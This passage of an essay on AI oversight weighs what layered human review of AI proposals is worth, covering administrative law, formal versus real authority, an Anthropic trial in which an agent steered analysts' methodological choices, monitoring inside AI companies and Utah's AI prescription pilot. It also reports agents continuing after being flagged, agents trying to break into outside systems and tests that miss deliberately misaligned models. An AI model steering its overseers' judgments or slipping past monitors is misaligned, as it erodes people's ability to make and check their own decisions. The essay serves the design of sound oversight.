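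In one of Lumbroso's software projects, a draft recommended that a setting be off by default. The draft explained why, so a collaborator checked the explanation against the code and found that the setting had been off since 2022. Lumbroso withdrew the recommendation and left the mistake in the record for later readers. He doesn't claim that this one case proves the method works, and a careful collaborator might have caught the error anyway. But the collaborator could check the premise only because someone had written it down.

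Sentencing in Virginia shows that a disparity can go unnoticed when judges don't have to record their reasons. For some nonviolent offenders, judges received a form with a checked box recommending an alternative to prison, based on a risk score. They could follow the recommendation or choose an ordinary prison sentence within the guidelines, without explaining the choice. The economists Stevenson and Doleac found that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12% to 24% longer than those they gave white defendants with the same risk score. The gap became visible only when the researchers compared large numbers of cases.

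Written reasons would have given an appeal court something to examine, though Lumbroso does not claim they would have narrowed the gap, since a judge can rationalize a biased sentence. In New Jersey, a judge who decides a civil case without a jury must state the facts and conclusions behind the decision. In 1980 the state's highest court reversed a judgment because the judge had not explained how he arrived at the sum he awarded.

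Engineers can also make up reasons, especially if they know what the panel wants to hear. Lumbroso draws on research by Lerner and Tetlock, who distinguished having to justify a decision in advance, to an audience whose views are unknown, from having to justify it afterward. The regulator should therefore ask for reasons along with the recommendation, and not reveal its own preferences until it has those reasons. The panel could also test a stated condition. If the engineers say their approval depends on the batteries, the panel can send them a version with half the batteries removed. If they approve that too, the batteries were probably not the real reason.

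### Judging how a decision was made

Many of the people who receive these reasons can't judge them. Courts are in this position when they review government agencies, which employ scientists and engineers to do work that legislators and judges can't. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks to administrative law, which governs such agencies, for ways to oversee a body that knows more than its overseers. Under that law, courts largely review how an agency reached its decision.

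A US court can check that an agency gave reasons and considered the whole record of evidence, even if the court can't tell whether the decision was correct. The reasons have to be the agency's actual ones, so its lawyers can't supply better ones later. A leading example is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The agency had dropped a rule requiring cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, after concluding that the seat belts carmakers planned to install would do little good. The Supreme Court set the decision aside, partly because the agency had not explained why it didn't simply require airbags. The judges could see that omission without knowing how an airbag works.

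Courts can also check whether the agency had the power to decide. As Caputo explains, Congress must give an agency a guiding principle, and must be very explicit if it wants the agency to settle a major question. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that courts should stop deferring to agencies' own readings of the laws that empower them. This is another reason for the legislature to decide whether the grid regulator may approve rules that nobody has fully read.

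A judge with no engineering training could ask useful questions about the grid rules, such as whether the engineers answered the hospital's objection, whether the file includes the tests that went badly, and whether the regulator considered trying the rules in one district first. The *Annals* eventually took a similar approach to computer proofs. Its editors announced that they would examine how the authors had tried to eliminate or reduce errors, but might not check the computer part line by line.

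Process review catches mistakes that leave a trace, such as an ignored objection or a missing test. It is much weaker when everyone makes the same mistake, because nobody objects and the file may look in order, as did the minutes of the board that approved GAO's fake medical device. Caputo also presents these lessons as preliminary, and courts developed them for human agencies that make decisions at a human pace.

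### What three reviewers catch

Suppose the engineers, the panel and the regulator each miss 10% of harmful proposals, and a proposal goes ahead only if all three approve it. If their errors are unrelated, 0.1% of harmful proposals get through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that 5% of harmful proposals contain a flaw that fools all three, perhaps because they rely on the same data, the same textbook or the same AI summary. Each reviewer still misses 10% overall, so each must miss about 5.3% of the remaining harmful proposals. The share that gets through is

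0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

That is about 5.0%, or 50 times as many as before. A fourth reviewer who has the same blind spot would barely reduce it.

Each layer also turns away some good proposals. If each reviewer independently refuses 5% of them, three reviewers together refuse 14.3% of good proposals. The table uses the earlier grid payoffs, in which 70% of proposals are good and worth 10 each, and the rest are worth −400 each. Refusing every proposal is worth 0.

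| Number of reviewers | Good proposals lost | Harmful proposals let through, unrelated errors | Average value, unrelated errors | Harmful proposals let through, 5% shared error | Average value, 5% shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 10% | −5.4 | 10% | −5.4 |
| 2 | 9.8% | 1% | 5.1 | 5.3% | 0.0 |
| 3 | 14.3% | 0.1% | 5.9 | 5.0% | 0.0 |
| 4 | 18.5% | 0.01% | 5.7 | 5.0% | −0.3 |

Three mediocre reviewers with unrelated errors turn a process that is worse than refusing everything into a very good one. With the shared error, residents would do about as well if the regulator refused every proposal. Adding a fourth reviewer makes things slightly worse in either case, because the extra caution does more harm than good. Reducing the shared error helps far more. If only 1% of harmful proposals got past all three reviewers, and each reviewer still missed 10% overall, the average value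 would rise from zero to about 4.7.

To find shared error, a regulator has to compare which harmful proposals its reviewers miss, because each reviewer misses 10% of them whether or not their errors are related. If the engineers and the panel both reviewed 100 deliberately flawed proposals, the engineers would miss about ten. The panel would miss about one of those ten if its errors were unrelated to the engineers', but about five with the shared error. This test can reveal a common blind spot only if whoever wrote the flawed proposals doesn't have it too.

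These figures hold only if every reviewer examines the proposal, so they still overstate the value of many real arrangements. If the panel and the regulator accept whatever the engineers approve, like Goldman's "non-discriminating reflector," the three layers are worth −5.4, the same as one.

Keeping reviewers independent can limit what they understand. Reviewers who never speak to each other are less likely to copy each other's mistakes, but they are also less likely to discover that one group assumed a fifth of a second and the other half a second. To address both problems, reviewers could write down their judgments separately, then meet to compare their assumptions. The regulator would need to keep the judgments from before and after the meeting to see whether anyone changed their mind because of an argument or because they were outnumbered.

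### Who answers for the verdict

Adding layers may also make each reviewer less careful. An engineer who knows that a panel and a regulator will review a proposal after her may hurry, and they may hurry because she has already checked it. Three reviewers who each miss half of the harmful proposals let through 12.5% of them even if their errors are unrelated, which is more than one careful reviewer who misses 10%.

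After a blackout, the engineers could say that they tested only the parts the company gave them and that the panel approved the rules. The panel could say that it relied on the engineers, and the regulator could say that it had no reason to doubt the panel. All of this might be true, and a resident who lost a relative would still have nobody to blame. In an interview with Filan (2021), Christiano compared people in a badly managed AI future to a very rich person whose instructions to subordinates somehow have no effect, and who can't find out what is happening or whom to hold accountable.

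The usual reply is that one named body can be responsible for the verdict even if many people contributed to it. Agency law already works this way when an agent passes a job to someone else. The regulator could sign the decision, publish its reasons, compensate residents if the rules fail and answer to the legislature, and it could not use the panel's approval as an excuse. Caputo suggests something similar for AI companies that let an AI work out when a system needs a full safety evaluation. The AI could do much of the technical work, but an accountable human might still need to accept or reject the result.

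The regulator could not follow the analysis, but it could have found out which parts nobody had checked and whether the reviewers had all used the same model, and it could have refused to approve the rules until someone built a second one. It is therefore fair to hold the regulator responsible for a mistake in the analysis, but only if it has the time, money and legal power to do those things. If the law obliges it to sign whatever the panel sends, naming it as the owner lets residents blame it for a decision it did not make.

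## Reviewers who depend on the AI they review

The fifth premise is that the reviewers' judgment of the AI's proposal remains their own. This may not hold even if the regulator has the time, money and power to reject the grid rules. If an AI system proposed the rules, it may also be the only thing that can explain them. The engineers may use it to summarize its own analysis, suggest which parts to test and draft the report for the safety panel, so the regulator may not be the one who decides on the rules.

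This premise can still hold when a reviewer takes help. An engineer who does her sums on a calculator still judges the rules herself. But suppose the AI had recommended the old rules on the same evidence. If the engineer would then have preferred them just as confidently, she was only passing on the AI's recommendation.

### Formal and real authority

Economists have studied a version of this problem in companies. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. For example, a chief executive may have the right to choose where the company builds its next factory, but if she knows nothing about factories and approves whatever the head of production suggests, he has the real authority.

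In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. The boss succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. A boss who is informed picks the project she likes best. A boss who isn't informed accepts the subordinate's proposal, because a blind choice could be disastrous and his is better than nothing on average. If neither is informed, they do nothing. The subordinate therefore in effect decides with probability

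(1 − E) × e

In the grid case, the regulator is the boss and the AI is the subordinate. If the regulator has a 5% chance of working out for itself which rules are best, and the AI has a 95% chance, the AI in effect decides in 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of cases. Adding reviewers changes this only a little. If three reviewers each have an independent 5% chance, at least one of them works out the best rules in about 14% of cases, and the AI still in effect decides in about 81%.

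The boss chooses how hard to study, and the model shows why she may choose not to. Suppose her best project is worth B to her, and there is a probability α that the subordinate's favorite is also hers. Otherwise his favorite is worth nothing to her. Her expected benefit, before counting the cost of studying, is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

Each increase in E is therefore worth B × (1 − αe) to her. If α is 0.9, that is 0.73B when the subordinate is informed 30% of the time, but only about 0.15B when he is informed 95% of the time. So as an AI gets better, its reviewer has less reason to study its proposals, even if she is perfectly conscientious.

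That may be fine for a company choosing factories. But in the model, a bad proposal is merely worthless to the boss, whereas a bad set of grid rules could kill a resident. The regulator wouldn't suffer that harm itself, so if it considers only its own interests, it will study the rules too little.

Aghion and Tirole also found that a boss can gain by giving up control, because subordinates put more effort into finding good projects when they expect to get their way. This reason hardly applies to software, which will analyze the grid just as thoroughly even if the regulator often overrules it.

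Real authority can legitimately belong to the AI if the people who assigned the job know that it does. Someone running late for dinner can tell a friend to order whatever the restaurant's card recommends. A legislature could openly decide to accept the AI's judgment about when a power line should disconnect. The problem arises when the legislature thinks it is getting the engineers' judgment.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

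In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss who knows enough to decide does so. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the same assumption about experts who use AI, that they make the decisions that matter while the AI writes the code and runs the numbers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this assumption on its own product.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) report the trial. They recruited 50 analysts who practiced causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. Each analyst worked with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs, to advise a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative had subsidized a voluntary advisory service for farms, and its board wanted to know whether to expand the service or end it. The service had to raise productivity by about 3% to 4% to be worth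 expanding, but the board had not said how to measure productivity.

The analysts had to make four decisions before they could answer:

- They could measure a farm's output per hectare or per dollar of operating costs.
- They could compare how farms changed after enrolling with how other farms changed over the same period, or compare the two groups directly and adjust for their differences.
- They could estimate the effect on enrolled farms only or on the whole membership.
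- They could count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produced more.

Both options were defensible each time. But each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to push it across the board's threshold, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial.

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. The agent had instructions, hidden from the analysts, to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly went against it.

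They chose the option their agent favored 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, the figure would have been 50%, because the coin flip that decided which option the agent favored would have matched their own preference half the time. Suppose that in a share s of decisions they would have followed the agent whichever option it favored, and in the rest they would have made the same choice regardless. Then s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.86, so s is 0.72, which matches the 72-point effect that Herdağdelen and colleagues estimated.

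A fifth coin flip set which final recommendation the agent favored, and the result was weaker. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to make a recommendation when the agent favored it. If the agent's lean had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time, so the result narrowly misses the usual 5% standard. The lean may also have led some analysts to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but the evidence for that was weaker still.

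The analysts do not appear to have kept control of the final answer. The agent's leans on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Herdağdelen and colleagues had not planned this comparison, which makes it less reliable, but we would expect this result if the earlier choices largely determined the estimate and the estimate largely determined the recommendation.

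### Whose reasons the analysts gave

Afterward, the analysts remembered most of their decisions correctly, and just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

That silence doesn't prove the analysts were unaware of the agent's influence. They had to explain why they chose a method, and a good argument for it is still good if someone else thought of it first. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or simply went along. Either way, a safety panel reading these explanations would have thought they were 50 independent judgments.

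Even when no AI is involved, people are bad at recognizing what influenced them. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment that showed estate agents and students house listings with altered prices. The prices swayed both groups about equally. The students admitted this, while most of the estate agents insisted that they had relied on the house, the neighborhood and their professional judgment.

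KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of how the agent influenced analysts in the Anthropic trial, reports that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. The agent rarely explained why a competent person might choose the other option. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. None of the analysts suspected that anyone had assigned the agent a position. Those who followed it every time were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else.

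Some analysts did form a view first, but when the agent disagreed with them, 60% switched. That was 53 percentage points more than when it agreed, so few of them would have changed their minds anyway. More experienced or better educated analysts were not reliably harder to sway, according to another Chinese report, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), but with only 50 participants, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference.

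### Defensible choices and real mistakes

Because both options were defensible, no analyst made a mistake just by following the agent. Someone with no strong opinion about how to weight farms has little reason to resist a sensible argument for either one. The trial's 86% is therefore a measure of influence rather than an error rate.

But a choice that statistics can't settle may still matter to the people it affects. Weighting farms by output makes the results of large farms count for more. A grid analysis could count each household equally or weight households by the electricity they use. Weighting by use would give less weight to a ventilator user in a small apartment than to a family heating a swimming pool. Technical experts could defend either option. The legislature gave that choice to the regulator, who hasn't made it if the AI chose and nobody noticed there was a choice.

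Unlike most AI agents, the agent in the trial was told to take a side, but ordinary agents have preferences too. KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran the agent without an assigned lean, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. This is in one respect worse than the coin flip, which sent different analysts in different directions, so anyone comparing their reports would have seen them disagree. Fifty teams using the same agent with its usual preferences might all agree, and a regulator could mistake their shared error for a consensus.

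It is less clear how an agent's preferences affect its own analysis. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which agents analyzed identical numbers presented as evidence about different claims. In all three subject areas, the agents reached a positive conclusion most often when the claim fitted the model's prior views, and least often when it didn't. But *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reports that telling two coding agents to hold a negative view of immigration did not detectably change their estimates of whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Among human researchers given the same question and data, personal views on immigration had been a major reason their answers differed. Analysis without AI can therefore be biased too, but a dozen researchers will usually have more varied biases than one model used a dozen times.

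The trial had other limits. It used a single task with invented data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and almost a third had two years' experience or less in analysis. Engineers who have run a grid for 20 years might be harder to sway. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

Some evidence suggests that the agent prevented mistakes. Of the analyses done with it, 6% had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 55% of those done without it, according to IT之家. Those percentages correspond to three flawed analyses out of 50 and six out of 11. The median time was 65 minutes with AI and 90 minutes without it. But the groups were not randomly assigned. 新智元 reports that the comparison group consisted of 11 people who had chosen not to use AI, and they may have differed from the others in other ways.

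Stronger evidence that AI can improve accuracy comes from tasks with known right answers. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft product that helps security analysts sort emails reported as attempted fraud. Analysts with the product gave verdicts 77% more accurate than the control group's. Bono works for Microsoft, but the effect is large enough to be hard to dismiss.

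This kind of help doesn't benefit everyone. The Transmitter also describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marked suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used it. A safety panel relies on its best engineers for similarly difficult cases.

Keeping AI away from the engineers would therefore be wasteful, because they might miss errors in the code without it. But catching more errors with AI's help doesn't give them a judgment of their own. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, warns that an analysis can look sound, and have every calculation correct, while depending on choices its author barely considered.

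### How little human reviewers see

The analysts worked beside their agent for an hour, but inside AI companies, most of what AI agents do never reaches a human reviewer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what the companies have published about this. Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior.

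At OpenAI, between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 records of agents' internal coding work went to a person for safety review. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records a week on the most-used internal platform. AI systems filter and summarize these, and people look at about 50. Since the monitors flag only one or two records per thousand, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people review roughly one in a million of all records, or fewer.

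These fractions don't measure how many problems get past the reviewers. Most agent activity is probably routine, and people couldn't usefully read tens of millions of records a week. A small sample may be enough if the monitors reliably pick out the cases that matter. Still, with fractions this small, human reviewers depend almost entirely on AI to decide what they see. If a monitor misses a problem, the reviewer will probably never get to judge it.

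People also take time to act on what they see. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent kept running for about another two and a half hours. A serious incident could produce thousands of flags at once. At 50 a week, reviewers would need almost two years to get through 5,000, although they would presumably work faster in an emergency.

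Pistillo and colleagues report that people at these companies still make the consequential decisions about whether to go ahead, such as whether to release a model. These are the decisions most like the grid regulator's. Pistillo and colleagues worry that human approval may become a formality, because people who receive prepared options and recommendations tend to approve them, and they cite the analysts' trial as evidence.

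### Testing the people who approve

Pistillo and colleagues propose testing the approvers by deliberately giving them flawed proposals and counting how many they reject. The US Transportation Security Administration already tests airport screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray displays. Medical laboratories must process samples whose results the examiners already know.

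Apollo Research has used planted failures to test AI monitors at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. This gap is odd, since the companies describe these reviewers as a safeguard and could test them fairly cheaply.

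A grid regulator could adapt the proposal to test premise 5, using a coin flip as in the analysts' trial. Over a year, it could mix 40 flawed proposals into an engineer's ordinary work. Half would come with an AI summary recommending approval, and the rest with the same technical material but no recommendation. If she caught 16 of the 20 flaws without a recommendation and only eight with one, the regulator would know that she can judge such proposals and that the AI's recommendations make her miss flaws. If she caught eight in both cases, she would need better training or more time, and hiding the AI's opinion would not help.

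The regulator would also need to include sound proposals, as in the mock studies for ethics boards. Even then, the results would probably overstate how well the engineer reviews. Pistillo and colleagues note that reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test, so an engineer may be less alert during routine reviews.

One good score wouldn't be enough for long, because people can lose skills they don't use or never acquire them. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomized trial with 52 software developers. Those with AI help scored lower on comprehension, except when they used it for explanations instead of handing over the work. A young engineer who has always had an AI write her reviews may never learn to review without it.

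### Deciding first and hearing the other side

A simple remedy is for reviewers to write down their own view before they see the AI's. KIberblick recommends this to software developers, and Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could ask for the user's opinion first. This remedy would have helped with the many decisions in which the agent spoke before the analyst had a position.

The trial also shows the remedy's limits, since most analysts who had already taken a side gave it up when the agent disagreed. Some may have been right to do so, if the agent had the better argument. But if engineers write down their first view, the panel can at least ask any who change their minds why they did.

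Another remedy is to have the AI present the best case for each option. This addresses the problem in the trial more directly, because the agent influenced people by arguing for one side when they often didn't ask about the other. Turner thinks users can already get much of this by telling their agents to point out each judgment call and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently.

Researchers have gone further and had AI systems debate each other. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked people questions about a story they had not read. Two AI debaters who had the text argued for different answers. The human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they answered without the debate or the text. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues tried debate on people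 who already held strong beliefs about COVID-19. These participants judged factual claims more accurately after hearing two AI advisers argue opposite sides than after consulting a single adviser. The 50 analysts were roughly in the position of those who consulted a single adviser.

AI critics, which look for faults in work without arguing for an alternative, have also done well. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) found that an AI critic caught more errors in computer code than people paid to review it, but the critic also reported problems that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many errors as it did alone, with fewer false alarms.

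These results are encouraging for premise 5 because they suggest that a reviewer can get help from AI without simply adopting one system's opinion. But the questions had right answers, unlike the farm analysts' decisions. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, a separate tool also confirmed that the debaters' quotations came from the story, so the judges had some facts that didn't depend on trusting either side. The grid engineers would need something similar, such as test results they had measured themselves. If both debaters are copies of the system that wrote the rules, they may also overlook the same flaw, and then neither will mention it to the engineers.

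When an AI can out-argue any reviewer, relying on decisions the reviewer made beforehand may be safer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that every consequential action by an AI agent should be traceable to a person, within the limits of what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterward. The paper found few documented systems that reliably meet all three conditions.

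Tracing an action to a person accomplishes little if she signed whatever the AI gave her. Limiting the AI's actions is more promising. The regulator could decide that no home with a registered ventilator may go without power for more than two hours, and require a simple separate program to block any planned cut that would break the rule. The regulator can understand that limit and the reasons for it without following the AI's analysis, and a clever argument on the day won't change it. The limit can't prevent a storm from bringing down a line, and the regulator has to think of the limit in advance, preferably without asking the AI which limits to set.

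### Proofs that nobody will read

In mathematics, people can sometimes check an AI's work without depending on the AI or understanding how it reached the answer. In September 2026, OpenAI's AI agents resolved the Millennium Prize Problem of whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can ever break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A computer has checked their proof.

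Pistillo and colleagues describe an OpenAI run in which about 10,000 agents ran together for 88 hours and generated 130 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models produce. A person working full time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read it all. Much of that text was presumably exploration and dead ends, but no reviewer could have followed the work as it happened.

When an AI finds a formal proof, a mathematician can learn whether it is valid by running a checking program, even if she has studied almost none of the argument. As with Hales's formal proof about stacking oranges, the program's result doesn't depend on how persuasive or reliable the author is. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she is informed about whether the theorem follows, so the AI has no real authority over whether she accepts the proof.

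Someone still has to judge whether the AI proved the right statement, just as with Kepler's conjecture. The official description of the Navier–Stokes problem accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Two are that smooth flows always stay smooth, and two are that they can break down even if any outside force on the fluid is smooth. If a formal version left out the condition on the force, the breakdown statement would be easy to prove, because a jagged force can make the flow jagged. The checker would accept that proof even though it wouldn't solve the problem. A mathematician can catch the omission by reading a page or so of definitions.

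For the grid, this suggests that the AI's analysis can be any length, but the claim it supports should be short enough for the regulator to judge. If the claim is that voltage stays within certain limits, the regulator's engineers can look for missing conditions, such as a heat wave or two lines failing at once. The regulator would still decide for itself what the rules have to achieve, even if nobody at the agency could have found the proof.

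Some computer scientists don't think a correct result is enough. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each paper submitted for its 2027 meeting to come with a video of an author explaining it. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The rule doesn't forbid using AI, but an author must be able to present the work.

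An explanation is weaker evidence of understanding than it used to be. The 50 analysts could explain their choices, but most relied partly on the agent's arguments. An author could record a fluent video in the same way. Unannounced questions are harder to prepare for. A safety panel could ask an engineer, without letting her consult the AI, what would happen to the hospital's supply if a line took twice as long to disconnect. She may not know the exact figure, but if she has judged the rules herself, she should be able to say what would fail first and why.

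## Bodies that approve AI actions on other people's behalf

The grid regulator is imaginary, but real bodies already approve AI actions for people who can't judge the AI themselves. Five questions, based on the premises, help in working out what such an approval is worth:

- Who appointed the body, and for whom does it act?
- What can it understand?
- What evidence may it see?
- Can it refuse?
- Can the people affected challenge its decision or withdraw?

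### Acne prescriptions in Utah

On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI issues new prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. According to KSL's local news report *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients pay for a $4.99 subscription, give their medical history and upload photographs of their face. The AI chooses from a fixed set of topical treatments and can't prescribe pills. It must turn away or refer anyone who is pregnant, is under 18 or has severe acne.

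State law ordinarily reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. But the Utah Code allows the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, to sign agreements that let companies use AI "despite a law or rule" that might otherwise prevent it. The agency that licenses doctors must also sign each medical agreement. Voters can therefore trace the pilot back to people they elected.

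The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) stops the licensing agency from enforcing certain rules against Nolla, but explicitly says that the state neither endorses nor approves the company's use of AI. The agreement also doesn't give consent on patients' behalf. Each patient still has to agree to treatment, much as a volunteer still has to agree to join a trial that an ethics committee has approved.

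The state also can't waive rules set by other authorities. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the law professor Sara Gerke asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed the FDA's permission before the pilot started. Utah's office answers such questions by saying that its agreements affect only state law, which is correct but leaves Gerke's question open.

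### How the AI earns lighter review

For the first 100 patients in the pilot, doctors approve every prescription before it goes out. For roughly the next 500, the AI issues the prescription and doctors review it afterward. After that, doctors check only a sample.

The company and the state describe the doctors' reviews differently. ASCO AI in Oncology, drawing on the company's announcement, reports daily reviews in the second stage and weekly ones in the third. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists weekly reviews and then monthly audits of at least 10% of prescriptions. The state also requires two independent doctors to approve each prescription in the first stage, while the company mentions one. These differences matter to patients because a doctor who reviews prescriptions once a week may find a bad one after the patient has used the drug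 for six days.

To move to the second stage, a pilot must show that doctors agree with the AI at least 95% of the time. The AI must also have missed no "hard stops," which are conditions, such as pregnancy, that require it to block the case or hand it to a person. If a patient has a severe reaction, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and go back to having doctors review everything.

One hundred patients provide fairly good evidence about agreement. If doctors would accept only 90% of the AI's prescriptions, it would have about a 6% chance of scoring 95 or better. The evidence about hard stops is much weaker because fewer patients have them. If ten of the 100 do, an AI that misses a quarter of such patients would also have about a 6% chance of catching all ten. The office asks for "hundreds of cases" before it reduces review, which would help, but Nolla's first stage covers only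 100 patients.

The AI can also look better than it is when doctors agree with it. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases. If they saw the AI's choice before making their own, some may have simply accepted it, as most of the analysts who worked with Claude did. And if a patient doesn't mention that she is pregnant, a doctor working from the same photographs and answers will miss it too. The state could learn more by having some doctors examine patients in person and write their own prescriptions before seeing the AI's.

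There is also some doubt about whom the reviewing doctors act for. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, is on the team of physicians overseeing the pilot. Under US securities law, a purchaser representative can't be an employee of the company selling the shares. The same reasoning applies here, because each disagreement a company doctor records could delay the company's move to the next stage. Utah partly compensates by having outside auditors review records of the AI's decisions with the patients' names removed.

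Even so, this is an easy case for layered review. A doctor can fully understand each of these prescriptions, and most mistakes will cause minor harm, such as a rash, rather than death, so modest evidence of the AI's competence is enough.

### What patients are told

Utah law requires a company to disclose when someone is dealing with an AI in a regulated occupation such as medicine. Each agreement must also list the other disclosures the company must make to its customers. Nolla has to label advertisements and disclose any sponsorship behind them, and it can't suggest that the state endorses its product. The state publishes the agreements, so patients can read the terms.

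A patient most needs to know whether a doctor will look at her prescription before she uses it, and the answer changes from stage to stage. The prescription itself could mislead her, because each one goes out under a human doctor's license, even if no doctor has looked at it. This ensures that someone is responsible, but a patient who sees a doctor's name may reasonably assume that the doctor examined her case. She would then be like the UK Biobank volunteers who didn't know they were missing anything. A sentence on the prescription, such as "No doctor has reviewed this," would correct that assumption.

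*Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) quotes a physician, Eric Bressman, who said of an earlier Utah pilot that the state had in effect given a medical license to something that isn't human. The office denies this because licensed doctors remain answerable for every prescription. But in the third stage, those doctors will assess perhaps one in ten of the prescriptions they answer for.

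Patients have good ways to object or leave. They can ask for a free consultation with a human doctor at any hour, without giving a reason, and they can stop using the cream. Nolla's terms of service can't limit its liability for medical harm, so a patient can still sue.

Doctors outside the company have less power. In the earlier pilot, an AI called Doctronic renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), dated the next day. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the board argued that it was best placed to judge whether a renewal met the standard of care. The AI office declined to suspend the pilot.

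According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), one question this pilot raised is whether doctors should be able to veto such a program. Expertise alone doesn't give the board a veto, and the legislature gave the decision to others. But when most of a state's medical board objects, the officials who overrule it owe the public a full explanation. The office has since tightened one of Doctronic's tests. The AI used to qualify for lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, and now has to complete 250 in each group of drugs. The board also has a working group that reviews new proposals.

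### Companies that approve their own AI

Inside AI companies, senior staff still make the largest decisions, such as whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues list responsible scaling officers, chief scientists, chief executives, and safety and security committees. A responsible scaling officer oversees how a company such as Anthropic applies its own safety policy.

All these people act for the company that appointed them. That gives them the right to spend its money and use its computers, but not to accept risks on behalf of outsiders. Customers can at least choose another product, but people who have never used the product don't have that option, even though AI agents can still affect them. Pistillo and colleagues cite incidents in which agents tried to break into government websites and other companies' systems.

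Company staff probably understand their model better than anyone else could, because they know how they built it and can question the engineers who trained it. But AI systems now produce many of the tests and summarize the results. One company acknowledged that its teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand." Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, warn that when developers use AI to oversee AI, people may struggle to verify the oversight.

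The evidence may also be less informative than it looks. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had trained to be misaligned, meaning to pursue goals their developers didn't intend. A committee learns little from a pass on such a test, however carefully its members read the results.

Company officers can refuse approval, at least formally. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group made recommendations, company leaders decided, and a board committee oversaw their decisions. The safety group had influence, but the power to refuse stayed with people who also had to worry about competitors. A chief executive who delays a model for safety reasons faces the drawbacks immediately, while the benefit goes mostly to people outside the company.

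### Certifying a fact and permitting an action

In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Pistillo and colleagues' summary of the findings, AI systems inside the company were probably helping it improve its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

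This finding of fact neither permits nor forbids anything. If METR had found that progress was four times as fast, Anthropic could still have continued as before, unless a law or its own policy required it to respond to progress that fast. A body that certifies facts therefore needs competence and access to evidence, but only a body that permits actions also needs standing to decide for the public. Confusing the two makes an approval look stronger than it is, as when a company announces that outsiders have "assessed" its model and readers think somebody allowed its release.

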